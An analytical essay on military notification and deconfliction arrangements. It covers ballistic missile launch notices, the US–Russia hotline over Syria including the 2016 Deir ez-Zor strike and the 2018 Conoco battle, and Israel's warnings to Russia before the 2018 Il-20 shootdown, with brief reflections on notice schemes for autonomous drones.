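China has no launch notice agreement with the United States and has not joined the Hague Code, so it decides each time whom to tell and when. On 6 July 2026 it fired a submarine-launched missile into the Pacific. *China's SLBM Test Underscores the Importance of a Ballistic Missile Launch Notification* (Rodgers, Lin and Li, 2026) reports that the United States and Japan had a few hours' notice and Australia about 23 hours.

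On 11 August the United States and 40 other governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. Their *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches*, published by Finland's Foreign Ministry (2026), argues that regular notice does not constrain military operations. China's ambassador dismissed the statement as political and said that China's earlier voluntary notices created no obligation. Beijing may also have a military reason to object, since Alberque and colleagues suggest it fears that notice would let American intelligence know when to watch.

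### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

Before launching a Black Brant XII research rocket in January 1995, Norwegian scientists notified the Russian foreign ministry, following the established procedure. For reasons that remain unknown, the information never reached the defence ministry. The crews of Russia's early warning system saw a rocket they had no reason to expect, and officers mistook it for a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin put Russia's strategic forces on high alert. According to Gottemoeller and Zhukov, he and his commanders spent several minutes considering whether to activate the briefcases that link them to the nuclear forces.

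Analysts disagree about how dangerous those minutes were. Gottemoeller and Zhukov call the episode perhaps one of the closest nuclear calls ever. A false alarm had reached President Yeltsin, who would have had only minutes to decide on a response if the attack had been real. But nobody ordered a launch, and a single missile would have been an odd start to a nuclear war because it would have left most of Russia's forces intact. The alert does not show that Yeltsin was inclined to fire.

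Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent to the Russian risk reduction centre would have reached the right people. That seems likely, since the centre is inside the defence ministry. But someone there would still have had to pass the notice on to the radar crews, and the 1988 agreement covered neither Norway nor research rockets.

In 2000 Russia and the United States tried to close this gap by agreeing to set up a joint centre in Moscow, where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early warning data, including data on other countries' launches. It never opened. The two governments disagreed over missile defence, funding, liability and tax. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states tend to last, while broad and intrusive ones often fail.

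### The Oreshnik notice

On 21 November 2024 Russia fired a new ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The Russian centre warned the United States thirty minutes before the launch, according to TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*. A Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed that the United States had received notice through nuclear risk reduction channels shortly before the launch, the Kyiv Independent reported in *Russia pre-notified US of 'Oreshnik' missile strike before attack on Dnipro*.

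Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said Russia had no duty to give notice because the Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile, not an intercontinental one. He described the warning as automatic. Two days later, in TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*, he also called it a responsible move by Russia. His remarks don't make clear whether an official chose to send the warning or the system sends one for every ballistic missile.

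Half an hour is much less than the 24 hours' notice that the 1988 agreement requires for the missiles it covers. The notice could still have helped American warning crews if it reached them before the missile appeared on their screens. The case shows that a government may give notice of an attack on one country to avoid alarming another.

### What continues after New START

New START required notices about much more than launches. In the first year of the full-scale war in Ukraine, these notices helped each side interpret how the other was moving its strategic forces. Russia suspended the treaty in February 2023. The United States kept sending notices until June, hoping Russia would resume. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

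The 1988 launch agreement does not depend on New START and remains in force. A 1989 agreement, which requires each side to give at least 14 days' notice of one major strategic exercise involving heavy bombers each year, is also still in force. The two governments can still recognise an announced missile test, but they no longer receive New START's regular notices about the rest of each other's strategic forces.

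The evidence that Russia and the United States still exchange launch notices is mostly indirect. Russia's foreign ministry said in October 2023 that it was still sending them. Alberque and colleagues infer that both sides complied in the months after New START expired because neither had accused the other of stopping. In August 2026 the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium wrote that the two countries had been fulfilling the 1988 agreement, without giving examples. Later that month Russia's foreign ministry rejected the American call for launch notices and said it did not consider the call addressed to Russia, according to Vedomosti's *МИД заявил о несостоятельности призывов США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). That would make sense if Moscow believes it already gives enough notice.

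### Notice for autonomous systems

Advance notice suits missile tests because they are fairly rare and planned well ahead. A ballistic missile is also predictable after launch, so the date, launch area and impact area give the other side most of the information it needs. An autonomous drone, by contrast, may stay in the air for hours, change course and choose what to approach. Even if State A told State B when every drone in the disputed strait took off, State B would still not know what might make one fire.

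The number of flights is another obstacle. If A has 40 drones and flies each one three times a day, it makes 120 launches a day, or almost 44,000 a year. That is about 21 times the number of New START notices that Washington and Moscow exchanged in 2022. In wartime the numbers can be far higher. In August 2026 Vedomosti reported that Russian air defences had destroyed 457 drones in one night.

Computers could write and translate notices on that scale if the format were simple enough. B would then have to pass the notices on to its radar crews and to any software that classifies drones as threats, and this kind of handover failed in Russia in 1995. A also could not give 24 hours' notice of a drone that it launches in response to something that has just appeared on its radar.

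Announcing areas and periods would probably be more practical than announcing individual flights. Governments already do this when they warn pilots and sailors to avoid a zone at certain times, often without saying what the hazard is. A 1994 agreement between China and Russia goes further by requiring each side to keep its ships and aircraft out of temporary danger areas that the other declares at sea. If a ship or aircraft strays in, the side that declared the area must suspend the dangerous activity until it has left. Under a 1996 agreement, India and China give notice of military aircraft that will fly within 10 kilometres of their disputed frontier, including their type, number, altitude and flight times.

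A could tell B in the same way that up to 40 armed drones will patrol a stated part of the strait until Friday and will not fire at anything outside it. A would give up some secrecy by doing this. B might also worry that A could use a permanent patrol as cover for an attack. Alberque and colleagues raise a similar concern about the India–Pakistan agreement, because it allows several launches within one window.

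A notice like this could not predict a malfunction, but if a drone left the announced area, B would know at once that it was not following the plan A had given. B could then ask A about it before deciding how to respond, provided B's own drones held their fire long enough for someone to ask.

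## The US–Russia air safety line over Syria

From October 2015, American and Russian officers used a telephone line to ask each other about aircraft and troops in Syria. When the line was busiest, they spoke more than a dozen times a day. This deconfliction line is unusually well documented because of a US investigation of one badly delayed call and the recollections of an officer who ran part of the system.

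### The October 2015 memorandum

Russia began air strikes in Syria at the end of September 2015 to save the government of President Bashar al-Assad. A US-led coalition was already bombing the Islamic State group (ISIS) there, so Russian and coalition aircraft were now flying in the same airspace with different aims. According to *Collision Avoidance* (Weiss and Ng 2019), Washington had almost no warning. A Russian three-star general walked into the US defence attaché's office in Baghdad and demanded that American aircraft stop flying over Syria, but they continued to fly.

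On 20 October the two defence ministries signed a memorandum of understanding. According to the Department of Defense's *Statement from Pentagon Press Secretary Peter Cook on Memorandum of Understanding*, it required crews to fly professionally and use specific radio frequencies. It also set up a communication line on the ground and a working group to deal with problems, but did not provide for sharing intelligence or targets. The US accepted Russia's request to keep the text secret, DW reported, so outsiders know the flying rules only in outline.

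American officials always called this "deconfliction", partly because US law barred the Pentagon from military cooperation with Russia. Moscow wanted more, and that October President Vladimir Putin complained that Washington would not tell him which targets were certainly terrorists or which places to avoid bombing.

Two weeks after the signing, one American and one Russian aircraft tested the radio procedure over south-central Syria for three minutes. A Pentagon spokesman said the test meant that crews would not be trying the procedure for the first time in an unplanned encounter (Defense News, 2015). On 17 November, Russia gave the United States advance notice of air strikes for the first time, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. That day, 12 Russian long-range bombers attacked ISIS, and other Russian aircraft launched 34 cruise missiles.

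### Who answered the telephone

The line ran from the Combined Air Operations Center at Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar, to Russia's air base at Khmeimim in western Syria. Military Times (2017) reported that colonels normally spoke for each side and that two- or three-star generals joined in rare cases. VOA's *As Syria War Tightens, US-Russian Military Hotlines Hum*, written by Reuters journalists who visited the American station in August 2017, reports that two native Russian speakers interpreted there and that the line carried 10 to 12 calls a day.

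Major General David Nahom told The Washington Times (2017) that the line was carrying 15 to 20 calls a day by early October. That daily total nearly matched the number of messages sent over the Moscow–Washington hotline during the whole Six-Day War. Traffic grew because the two campaigns were converging on the last ISIS territory in eastern Syria.

Officers scheduled some calls, and at other times the Russians rang to ask whether the coalition had friendly troops at a place they were about to bomb. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, the US air commander in the region, said in AFP's *Safety calls increase between US, Russia militaries* (2017) that the Americans told the Russians where they would be operating but withheld the specifics. A Russian officer could therefore learn which area to avoid without learning the target. Making an intention clear could take several calls.

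By late 2017 the line was one of several connections between the two militaries.

| Who spoke | Main business |
|---|---|
| The chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff and the chief of the Russian General Staff | Disputes that commanders in the region could not settle |
| Three-star officers on the two general staffs | Complaints and procedures |
| The coalition commander and the Russian commander in Syria | Ground operations and threats to bases |
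| Air operations staffs at Al Udeid and Khmeimim | Flights and air strikes |
| Ground operations staffs in Kuwait and at Khmeimim, from summer 2017 | Movements of troops and allied forces |
| Aircrews, by radio | Encounters in the air |

The separate ground staff was created after a Russian threat in mid-2017. The Russian commander, Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitsky, telephoned the coalition commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, and gave American forces 48 hours to leave al-Tanf, a small base near the Jordanian border, or face attack. Townsend asked whether they were going to talk or fight, and Zarudnitsky said he preferred to talk. A young airman on night duty in Qatar had to interpret the call.

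Robert Hamilton, the army colonel who then came to run the new ground cell, explains in an essay for the Stanley Center that having an interpreter in the same room let a commander mute the telephone and discuss what the Russians had just said. The ground staff had a harder job than the air staff. Both militaries had good radar coverage of most of Syria and could see each other's aircraft, but nobody had a complete picture of the many militias on the ground.

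### The strike near Deir ez-Zor in September 2016

On 16 September 2016 coalition drones began watching an area near Deir ez-Zor, an eastern city where ISIS was besieging Syrian army garrisons. Analysts wrongly decided that a vehicle there belonged to ISIS. When it joined a group of armed men without recognisable uniforms, the analysts took them for ISIS as well, though the men were probably fighting for Assad.

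Oakford (2016), writing for the monitoring group Airwars, describes two warnings that went unheeded. An analyst who saw a tank in the video typed into a military chat room that this could not possibly be ISIS. Shortly before the attack, someone else pointed out a possible flag, and nobody acknowledged the warning.

The operations centre then telephoned the Russians to tell them about the strike in advance, which it had never done before. The caller said the target was nine kilometres south of the airfield, but it was actually nine kilometres south of the city, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces*. The Russians did not object. Brigadier General Richard Coe, who led the US investigation, thought the error might explain why, but could not be certain.

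Aircraft from four countries began bombing at 1:55 p.m. on 17 September. Coe told reporters, including CNN (2016), that Russian officers telephoned the operations centre and asked for their usual contact, who was on the other side of the base. The colonel who had answered offered to pass on a message, but the Russians hung up, meaning to call back. When they did, their contact had still not arrived, and they chose to wait on hold. The coalition stopped bombing as soon as the Russians explained that the aircraft were hitting Syrian forces.

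The strikes ended 27 minutes after the first Russian call. Air Force Times reports that 15 of the 37 strikes took place in that time. Oakford also gives a total of 37, while CNN quotes Coe as saying 15 of 32. If the total was 37, then 22 strikes took place before the first call, and answering it immediately could not have prevented them. The wrong location may therefore have done more harm than the wait, because a correct one would have let the Russians object before the first bomb fell.

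The official findings, in U.S. Air Forces Central Command's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016), attribute the delay to Russian officers waiting for "a familiar U.S. counterpart". The published findings don't explain why the officers would not tell the colonel. The officers may have doubted that a stranger would act on the message, or their orders may have named the person to speak to. Coe recommended that each side give critical information to whoever is available. Pellerin's *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation* reports that the command had already changed its use of the line by the time the findings appeared in November.

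The investigators could confirm 15 deaths and believed the true number was higher. Russia counted 62, and the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights gave figures of up to 90. The strike came five days into a ceasefire that Washington and Moscow had negotiated. Two days later the Syrian military, which had itself violated the ceasefire, declared it over.

A call over the line eventually stopped the attack. In a passage quoted by Ynet, the investigators wrote that the outcome could have been worse "had the Russians not called". The call worked because the coalition did not want to hit Syrian troops and only needed to be told of its mistake.

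### The Su-22 and the suspensions that Russia announced

In April 2017 the United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian airfield after an alleged chemical attack, and Russia said it would stop using the line. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the Pentagon declined to discuss the line's status in response. But by late May, Harrigian told journalists that the two sides were using it more than before.

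Russia made a similar announcement in June. Pro-Assad forces had attacked a town south of Tabqa, on the Euphrates, that was held by the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a US-backed Kurdish and Arab force. Coalition aircraft flew over as a show of force, and coalition officers contacted the Russians to calm the situation, but the attack continued. A few hours later, a Syrian Su-22 dropped bombs near SDF fighters, and an American F/A-18 shot it down. US officials told Reuters that two Russian fighters watched from above, with an American F-22 higher still.

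The Russian defence ministry said the coalition had not used the line. It suspended the memorandum and announced that its air defences would track and target coalition aircraft west of the Euphrates. But within days a coalition spokesman hinted that the two sides were still in contact, according to Task & Purpose's *US Coalition Hints It Might Still Be In Contact With Russian Forces*. Coalition aircraft kept flying in the area, and by August the staffs were speaking 10 to 12 times a day.

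Weiss and Ng (2019) found that Russia had announced several suspensions but that the line had never shut down. Russia had an interest in keeping it open because its pilots were flying among coalition aircraft. The Pentagon's silence in April probably helped too, by letting Moscow protest in public without having to act on its words.

The Su-22 case also showed that the line gave the United States no direct way to warn Syrian forces. Defense Secretary James Mattis said the United States arranged these matters with the Russians, not with the Syrian government. An American request could reach a Syrian pilot only if a Russian officer chose to pass it on and a Syrian commander agreed to obey it.

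### The Euphrates as a boundary

Commanders also kept their ground forces apart with dividing lines, informally from 2016 and then through a series of agreements in summer 2017. The boundary ran in an arc from southwest of Tabqa to the Euphrates and then followed the river downstream. US-backed forces stayed east of it and Assad's forces stayed west, with exceptions for Tabqa and al-Tanf. The two sides recognised a 55-kilometre zone around al-Tanf.

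Russia soon tried to move the boundary. It asked for a "zone of exclusive operations" on the east bank, 30 kilometres deep and 130 kilometres wide, and later for one that reached the Iraqi border. The Americans refused both, according to Hamilton's *Russian and American De-confliction Efforts in Syria* (2018). In September the two sides sent delegations to Amman, Jordan, to settle the matter in person. The night before they met, Russian and Syrian troops crossed the river near Deir ez-Zor. The United States let them keep this foothold provided they did not enlarge it.

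A second meeting in October produced a draft that extended the boundary to the Iraqi border and allowed aircraft to cross after giving notice. Lawyers in Washington objected to a few words, and Moscow's response is unknown. The two armies reached the border before either capital had approved the text, but Hamilton recalls that both generally followed its terms. Weiss and Ng report that officers agreed in November to the extended boundary and notice before crossings.

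Pilots were less disciplined. The coalition counted six to eight Russian and Syrian flights east of the river each day in late 2017, about a tenth of all flight activity. In one incident, a Russian Su-25 nearly collided with an American F-22. A coalition spokesman said pilots found it increasingly hard to tell deliberate tests from honest mistakes. He said his greatest concern was that they would shoot down a Russian aircraft because it seemed to be a threat.

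The pilots held their fire. An autonomous aircraft ordered to treat every crossing as an attack would have had grounds to shoot six to eight times a day, even though the two sides had an agreed boundary and a working telephone line. A machine can use a boundary to locate an intruder but not to determine why it has come. Over the Euphrates, the pilots and the officers who called Khmeimim made that judgement.

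### The battle near the Conoco plant in February 2018

The deadliest clash of the Russian intervention began from the foothold east of the river. In early February 2018, fighters gathered there, including Russian mercenaries from the Wagner Group, a private military company. SDF fighters and American special forces held a position a few kilometres away at a former Conoco gas plant.

Harrigian described the events a week later in U.S. Central Command's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018). The coalition watched the build-up for a week and used the line to remind Russian officers that its troops were there. On the evening of 7 February, artillery and tank rounds hit the SDF position, and 300 to 500 fighters advanced behind them. Coalition officers immediately called the Russians, then approved strikes. Aircraft and artillery fired on the attackers for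 more than three hours.

The two staffs stayed in contact throughout. Harrigian described the conversations as professional but would not tell reporters whether the Russians had objected to the strikes. According to Weiss and Ng, the Russian officers had dismissed the warnings and denied any connection with the Russian-speaking fighters. The first American estimate was about 100 dead. Mike Pompeo, the CIA director, later told senators that "a couple hundred Russians were killed" (Turnham, 2018, *What is the US-Russian hotline being used as possible Syria strike looms?*).

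Analysts still disagree about whether the denial was true. Hamilton thinks Russia probably approved the attack or at least knew of it beforehand, and that Moscow used mercenaries so that it could disown them if they failed. Weiss and Ng consider the public evidence too thin to decide. American intelligence reportedly intercepted a claim by Yevgeny Prigozhin, who controlled Wagner, that a Russian minister had approved the attack. But Prigozhin and the defence ministry were also reportedly at odds, so the officers at Khmeimim may not have known the plan.

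In either case, nobody on the Russian end of the line would order the attackers to stop. A government could disown an unmarked autonomous drone in the same way, and the drone would have no crew to identify. The caller would then know only that nobody had recalled the drone.

The denial still helped the Americans. Once Russian officers had said the attackers were not theirs, the coalition could strike with less fear of war with Russia, and Moscow could hardly retaliate for men it had disowned. According to Turnham, US officials said that because of the line there was never a chance of direct conflict between the two countries' regular forces. That may overstate how safe the night was, since American aircraft killed Russian citizens, but the Russian military did not respond.

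Another group of Russian mercenaries moved forward east of the Euphrates that March. This time General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, spoke to General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the Russian General Staff, and the group pulled back. Mattis credited "Russian direction". Moscow could evidently restrain such forces when it wanted to, at least after a defeat and at the request of a more senior officer.

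### Harassed drones and the line after Assad

In 2022 and 2023, Russian fighters harassed remotely piloted American MQ-9 drones over Syria. In July 2023, Russian pilots released parachute flares in the drones' path, and one flare damaged an MQ-9's propeller, but its crew flew it home. Russia accused the United States of breaking the agreed rules by flying drones without coordination. Because the memorandum is secret, outsiders cannot check either side's complaints against its text.

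Harassing an aircraft with nobody aboard probably seemed less dangerous to the Russian pilots, because a crash would not have killed any Americans. But Russian forces also took risks with people. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Ground Deconfliction with the Russians in Syria* (2020) describes how a Russian vehicle rammed an American one in August 2020, injuring US soldiers. By then the two militaries had been talking to each other in Syria for almost five years.

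Assad fell in December 2024, and the United States later drew down its forces in Syria, leaving the two staffs with much less they needed to discuss. It is unclear whether anyone still answers the line. As in 2017, officers may keep talking after their government announces a suspension, so public statements are a poor guide to whether such a line is working.

### Why it worked, and what it could not fix

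American and Russian aircraft flew close to each other over Syria for years without shooting each other down. The line helped, but it is hard to say how much, because neither government wanted a war and both could see most of the traffic on radar. Routine cases give better evidence of its value. Before a strike, a Russian officer could ask whether friendly troops were in the area and change the target if they were. Incidents avoided in this way would seldom have become public.

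Daily use kept the staffs in practice, so when an emergency came, the telephone worked, an interpreter was on duty and each side knew how the other phrased things. The two sides could also use the line to settle small complaints before they escalated. Military Times reported that when a Russian fighter made an unprofessional intercept of an American refuelling aircraft, US officers objected and the Russians apologised.

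People on the line understood each other better when they recognized the voice at the other end, and Hamilton valued interpreters who could work out what a Russian officer meant beyond the words. But the strike near Deir ez-Zor shows the risk of relying on one person. Staffs can keep most of the benefit of familiarity if they know each other well and still agree that anyone who answers must take an urgent message.

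The line's narrow purpose made it easier to maintain. Weiss and Ng argue that avoiding accidents required relatively little trust or political capital, whereas joint operations against ISIS would have required sharing intelligence. The two sides could tell each other where their aircraft would be without first agreeing on Assad's future. The two militaries also kept the substance of their talks private, which made it easier to back down.

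The safety arrangements helped little when one side was creating the danger on purpose. In June 2016 Russian aircraft bombed the garrison at al-Tanf, and American officers used the line to have the attack called off. Ninety minutes later the Russians struck again and ignored radio calls on the agreed emergency frequencies. At a video conference two days after the attack, US officials complained that the strikes had continued even after they tried to alert the Russians, according to DoD News' *DoD Officials Express Strong Concerns Over Russian Airstrikes in Syria* (2016).

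The same thing happened repeatedly in September 2017, as the SDF advanced down the east bank of the Euphrates. The Russian headquarters would call or e-mail that it was about to strike ISIS in a certain place. The Americans would answer that SDF fighters and US advisers were there and ask the Russians to cancel. Most of the strikes went ahead, and one attack wounded ten SDF fighters. Hamilton believes the Russians were raising the danger to force a conversation about their exclusive zone.

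In these cases the Russians had received and understood the message, so a faster line or a better translation would not have helped. The Americans had more success when they used the line to explain what they would do. They warned that they would protect their forces and that their advisers were among the SDF, so another strike could lead to direct combat between the two countries. The Russians then agreed to the first meeting in Amman.

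Russian officers could not always stop pro-Assad forces, even when they tried. On 18 May 2017 a convoy of pro-Assad militia drove towards al-Tanf, and American and Russian officers spoke several times by telephone. The Russians tried to stop the convoy, but it kept coming. American aircraft made a show of force, fired warning shots and then destroyed two of the convoy's vehicles.

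## Israel's warnings to Russia and the loss of the Il-20 in 2018

Russian officers at Khmeimim also answered a hotline from Israel, whose air force was bombing the forces Russia had come to help. Israel called to keep Russian troops and aircraft out of danger, but every warning could alert the target. On 17 September 2018, an Israeli officer called shortly before a strike near the port of Latakia. By Russia's timeline, a Syrian missile hit a Russian Il-20 reconnaissance aircraft 24 minutes after the call, killing all 15 people aboard.

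### The 2015 arrangement

Israel reached its agreement with Russia a month before the United States reached its own. On 21 September 2015 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu met Vladimir Putin in Moscow and agreed on a "joint mechanism" to prevent misunderstandings, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Israel, Russia agree to consult on military operations over Syria* (2015). *Israeli, Russian deputy military chiefs to coordinate on Syria* (2015) reported that the two deputy chiefs of staff would lead teams to discuss air, naval and electromagnetic operations. By 15 October a telephone line connected Russia's aviation command centre at Khmeimim with an Israeli air force command post, according to Naharnet's *Russia Says 'Hotline' with Israel Set Up to Avoid Syria Sky Clashes*. The Israeli command post was at the Kirya, the military headquarters in Tel Aviv.

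In November 2015 an Israeli air force officer called the arrangement a matter of "picking up the phone and talking", but said that Israel would not notify anyone before its strikes (Russian Aviation, *Israeli Air Force says direct line to Moscow prevents possible air incidents*, 2015). By 2018 Israel was giving Russia notice of at least some strikes. That April the Kremlin complained that it had received no warning of a strike on Syria's T-4 air base (JNS, *Israel notified US ahead of Syrian airstrike*), but a month later an Israeli spokesman said that Israel had informed the Russians before a series of large raids (The Moscow Times, *Israel Informed Russia Ahead of Strikes in Syria Following Netanyahu-Putin Meeting*).

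Russia had no say in the Israeli strikes and did not want one. Amidror (2018), a retired Israeli general, explains in *Common objectives, separate interests* that neither government wanted Russia to be held responsible for them. He adds that Israel used its own intelligence to locate Russian soldiers, because they often shared bases with Syrian troops. He gives the line and its staff much of the credit for the fact that hundreds of Israeli strikes since 2015 had not harmed one Russian soldier.

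Israel also showed restraint when Russian pilots made mistakes. In late 2015 its defence minister disclosed that Russian aircraft had crossed into Israeli airspace several times without a clash, according to FDD (2015), an American think tank. Less than a week earlier, Turkey had shot down a Russian bomber near its border.

### Notice against surprise

Israel risked alerting its targets when it warned Russia of a strike. It was attacking Iranian forces, the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah and the Syrian sites that supplied Hezbollah, and Russia was fighting on their side. A Russian officer could pass the warning on, and even if he did not, a Russian aircraft that suddenly left the area might give the strike away. When American officers told the Russians which area to avoid, they were not warning a partner of Russia, because the target was ISIS and Russia was bombing it too.

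Israel usually gave Russia several minutes' notice, according to JNS's *Russia will start to demand extra notice of Israeli airstrikes*, which argued that a longer warning would endanger Israeli pilots and help Iranian agents hide their equipment. With ten minutes' notice, an aircraft flying at 400 kilometres an hour can get 67 kilometres away, but a lorry carrying missile parts can drive ten kilometres and an air defence crew can switch on its radar. With one minute's notice, the lorry can drive only a kilometre, and the aircraft can fly less than seven.

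Russia considered the exchange one-sided. Its defence ministry said it had sent Israel 310 notices since 2015 and received only 25, all shortly before air strikes. RT's *‘Criminal negligence’ or disregard to Russia-Israel ties* compared those 25 with more than 200 Israeli strikes in the previous 18 months alone, or at most one notice for every eight strikes. But Russia's notices concerned activity near the Israeli border, and Russia had little to lose by sending them because Israel was not the target. One Israeli call may also have covered several strikes, and some strikes were probably far from any Russians.

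Israel could name an area to avoid without revealing the target. A larger area hides the target better, but a pilot can't use a warning about the whole of northern Syria to decide which way to turn.

### The night of 17 September 2018

The Israeli jets were attacking a Syrian military facility. The Israeli military said the next day that equipment for making accurate weapons was about to be moved from there to Hezbollah on Iran's behalf (IDF, 2018).

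Russia's defence ministry presented its timeline on 23 September. The human rights group Equipo Nizkor republished a long TASS report of the briefing, *Israeli Air Force solely to blame for Il-20 crash* (2018). Dawn (2018) gives the time of the Israeli call, and Defesa Aérea & Naval's *Rússia mostra passo a passo como Israel causou a derrubada do Il-20* covers the start of the flight. Israeli officials briefed reporters after a delegation led by the air force commander, Amikam Norkin, visited Moscow. Ynet's *Senior official* and Arab News' *Israel showed Russia proof Syria to blame for downed plane* (2018) report what they said. The officials described the order of events but gave no clock times, so all the times below come from the Russian account. They are local times, which were the same in Syria, Israel and Moscow that night.

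| Time | Russian account | Israeli account |
|---|---|---|
| 20:31 | The Il-20 is on a mission over Idlib, in north-western Syria | |
| 21:39 | An Israeli officer calls to say that Israel will strike in the north of Syria. Russia orders the Il-20 back to Khmeimim | The warning came "much longer than one minute" before the attack |
| 21:40 | Four F-16s bomb targets near Latakia | The Il-20 was east of Latakia, dozens of kilometres from the target |
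| 21:51 | Syrian batteries begin firing. The F-16s withdraw to 70 km off the coast and start jamming radars | Syria fired more than 20 missiles over more than 40 minutes, most of them after the jets had reached Israel |
| 21:59 | One F-16 turns back towards the coast and approaches the Il-20, which is preparing to land | |
| 22:03 | A Syrian S-200 missile hits the Il-20, and its captain reports a fire | The jets had already landed when Syria fired at the Il-20 |
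| 22:07 | The Il-20 disappears from radar | |
| 22:29 | A Russian duty officer tells Israel that the aircraft is in distress and demands that the jets leave. An Israeli lieutenant acknowledges the message | |
| 22:40 | The F-16s leave | |

### What can be checked

Both governments agree that Israel called before it bombed, that a Syrian missile destroyed the aircraft and that 15 people died. Norkin's delegation played a recording of the warning in Moscow and left a copy, but outsiders have only the two sides' descriptions of it, so they cannot verify its length or wording.

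The two accounts of the timing are closer than the public argument suggested. Russia said the warning came less than a minute before the strike, while Israeli officials said it came more than a minute before, or much more, but gave no figure. Russia's complaint about the location is more serious. According to RT, the Israeli officer spoke of "industrial facilities" in northern Syria and did not say where the jets were. Latakia is on the north-western coast, so the description was vague but not plainly false. In the briefings, Israeli officials answered that they had followed the standard procedures.

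Russia changed its account of the timing. It first said the aircraft had disappeared at about 23:00, according to DW's *Russia*, almost an hour later than in its final timeline. On 18 September the defence ministry's spokesman, Igor Konashenkov, said the strike took place at about 22:00, when the Il-20 was nearby and about to land, TASS reported. He accused the Israeli pilots of using it as cover. In the final timeline the bombs fell at 21:40, a minute after the call, when the Il-20 had barely started for home. This fits Israel's claim that the Il-20 was far from the target. It also means the accusation that the pilots used the Il-20 as cover now rests on what one F-16 did at 21:59.

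The two accounts of where the jets were at that time contradict each other. On 24 September Konashenkov presented data from the radar of a Russian S-400 air defence system at Khmeimim. According to TASS, he said the radar showed the missile heading towards an F-16, then turning and hitting the Il-20 at 22:02:45, with all four jets still off the coast. JNS's *Israeli report details how Syrian fire took down plane* describes a 40-page report that Israel gave Moscow. Flight times don't settle which account is right, because Latakia is a little under 300 kilometres from Israel, and a jet that left at 21:40 and flew at 900 kilometres an hour could have been back in Israeli airspace by 22:00.

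The call at 22:29 might settle whether Israel had aircraft in the area. If it had none, the lieutenant had good reason to say so when the Russian officer demanded that Israeli aircraft leave. If anyone recorded the call, both governments can check what he said.

Israel had little to gain from the loss of a Russian crew. Justin Bronk, an air power analyst, thought it very unlikely that the Israelis had planned the shootdown, according to Business Insider's *Syria's air defenses kill 15 Russian airmen in the latest embarrassing blunder* (2018). He said they might have hoped the Il-20's presence would persuade the Syrians not to shoot.

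### Would a faster line have saved the aircraft?

Probably not. The notice was short because Israel chose to call late, and a quicker connection would have added a few seconds at most.

A minute's warning was too short to move the Il-20 before the bombs fell, but on Russia's timeline the missile hit the aircraft 24 minutes after the call, enough time to fly 160 kilometres at 400 kilometres an hour. Konashenkov said the vague location in the warning made it impossible to guide the crew to safety. Russian officers had expected an attack near the aircraft's patrol area, so they called it back to Khmeimim, which is only about 20 kilometres from Latakia. If that is right, the warning brought the crew closer to the strike, and they might have been safer without it. Naming Latakia as the target would have helped more than calling several minutes earlier.

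The line connected Israel to Russian officers at Khmeimim but did not reach the Syrian battery. Before the strike, Israel needed its warning kept from Syrian air defences, because it would have helped them shoot at Israeli pilots. Once the bombs had fallen, the strike was no longer a secret. Russian officers then had 11 minutes before the first Syrian launch, and 23 before the Il-20 was hit, to tell the battery that a Russian aircraft was coming in to land. They could have done this without passing on anything Israel had told them. The timeline reported by TASS and RT includes two calls between Russia and Israel but none to the battery. Improving the Israeli line could not have fixed this lack of communication between Russia and its ally Syria.

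The battery also failed to recognise the aircraft. Armed forces usually identify friendly aircraft with friend-or-foe equipment. A radar station sends a coded radio query, and a friendly aircraft automatically sends back the right reply. Konashenkov said the Russian and Syrian systems were different, so the Il-20 could have looked to the Syrians like a group of Israeli jets. The Il-20 also reflected far more radar energy than an F-16, which made it the easier target. Bronk said the S-200 could not tell a fighter from a large aircraft. Amidror blamed the crews instead, since an Il-20 flies more slowly than a fighter and in a different pattern.

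Compatible equipment could have identified the Il-20 within seconds, without a phone call. It is the only one of these remedies fast enough for a battery that fires automatically, and without it such a battery might have shot the plane down even sooner.

### After the shootdown

The next day, Israel's military expressed sorrow and, unusually, admitted carrying out the strike. Putin called the loss the result of a "chain of tragic accidental circumstances", although his defence ministry continued to blame Israel alone. The recording and Norkin's visit came too late to help the crew, but they gave Putin evidence to consider before deciding how to respond.

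Russia still made Israeli flights more difficult. A week after the shootdown, it announced that Syria would receive S-300 air defence systems within two weeks (Al-Monitor, 2018). Defence Minister Sergei Shoigu also promised Syrian command posts automated control systems that would identify Russian aircraft. These addressed the fault in the battery more directly than new missiles did. That autumn, satellite images showed four air defence batteries at a site in north-western Syria, and Israeli television reported that Moscow would demand longer notice of strikes. It is unclear whether Israel agreed. An Israeli official had said that the two sides could improve the mechanism but that Israel's freedom of movement was "paramount".

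The dispute over Israeli strikes continued. In July 2021 a source close to the Russian defence ministry said Moscow was changing the rules to limit them, according to Israel Hayom's *Senior Russian official confirms Moscow thwarting Israeli attacks on Syria* (2021). But the arrangement survived Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Israel Hayom's *Military coordination with Israel on Syria to continue, Russia says* (2022) reported that Russia gave this assurance within days of the invasion.

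In November 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel had strained its relations with Moscow, Bloomberg reported that Israel no longer warned Russia before every strike. JNS's *Israel stopped warning Russia of Syria strikes*, which summarises that report, mentions two raids in late October without notice. If Russia's count of 25 notices was roughly right, Israel had never warned it before every strike, so the change may have been smaller than the report suggested.

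By then Israel was also sending messages to the Syrian military. New Lines Magazine's *Inside Israel's Shadow War Against Iran in Syria* describes documents from 2023 in which an Israeli operative known as Moses threatened a stronger attack and, weeks later, listed targets that Israel had struck. Those messages put pressure on Syria, but an air-defense battery could not have used them to determine which aircraft to spare.

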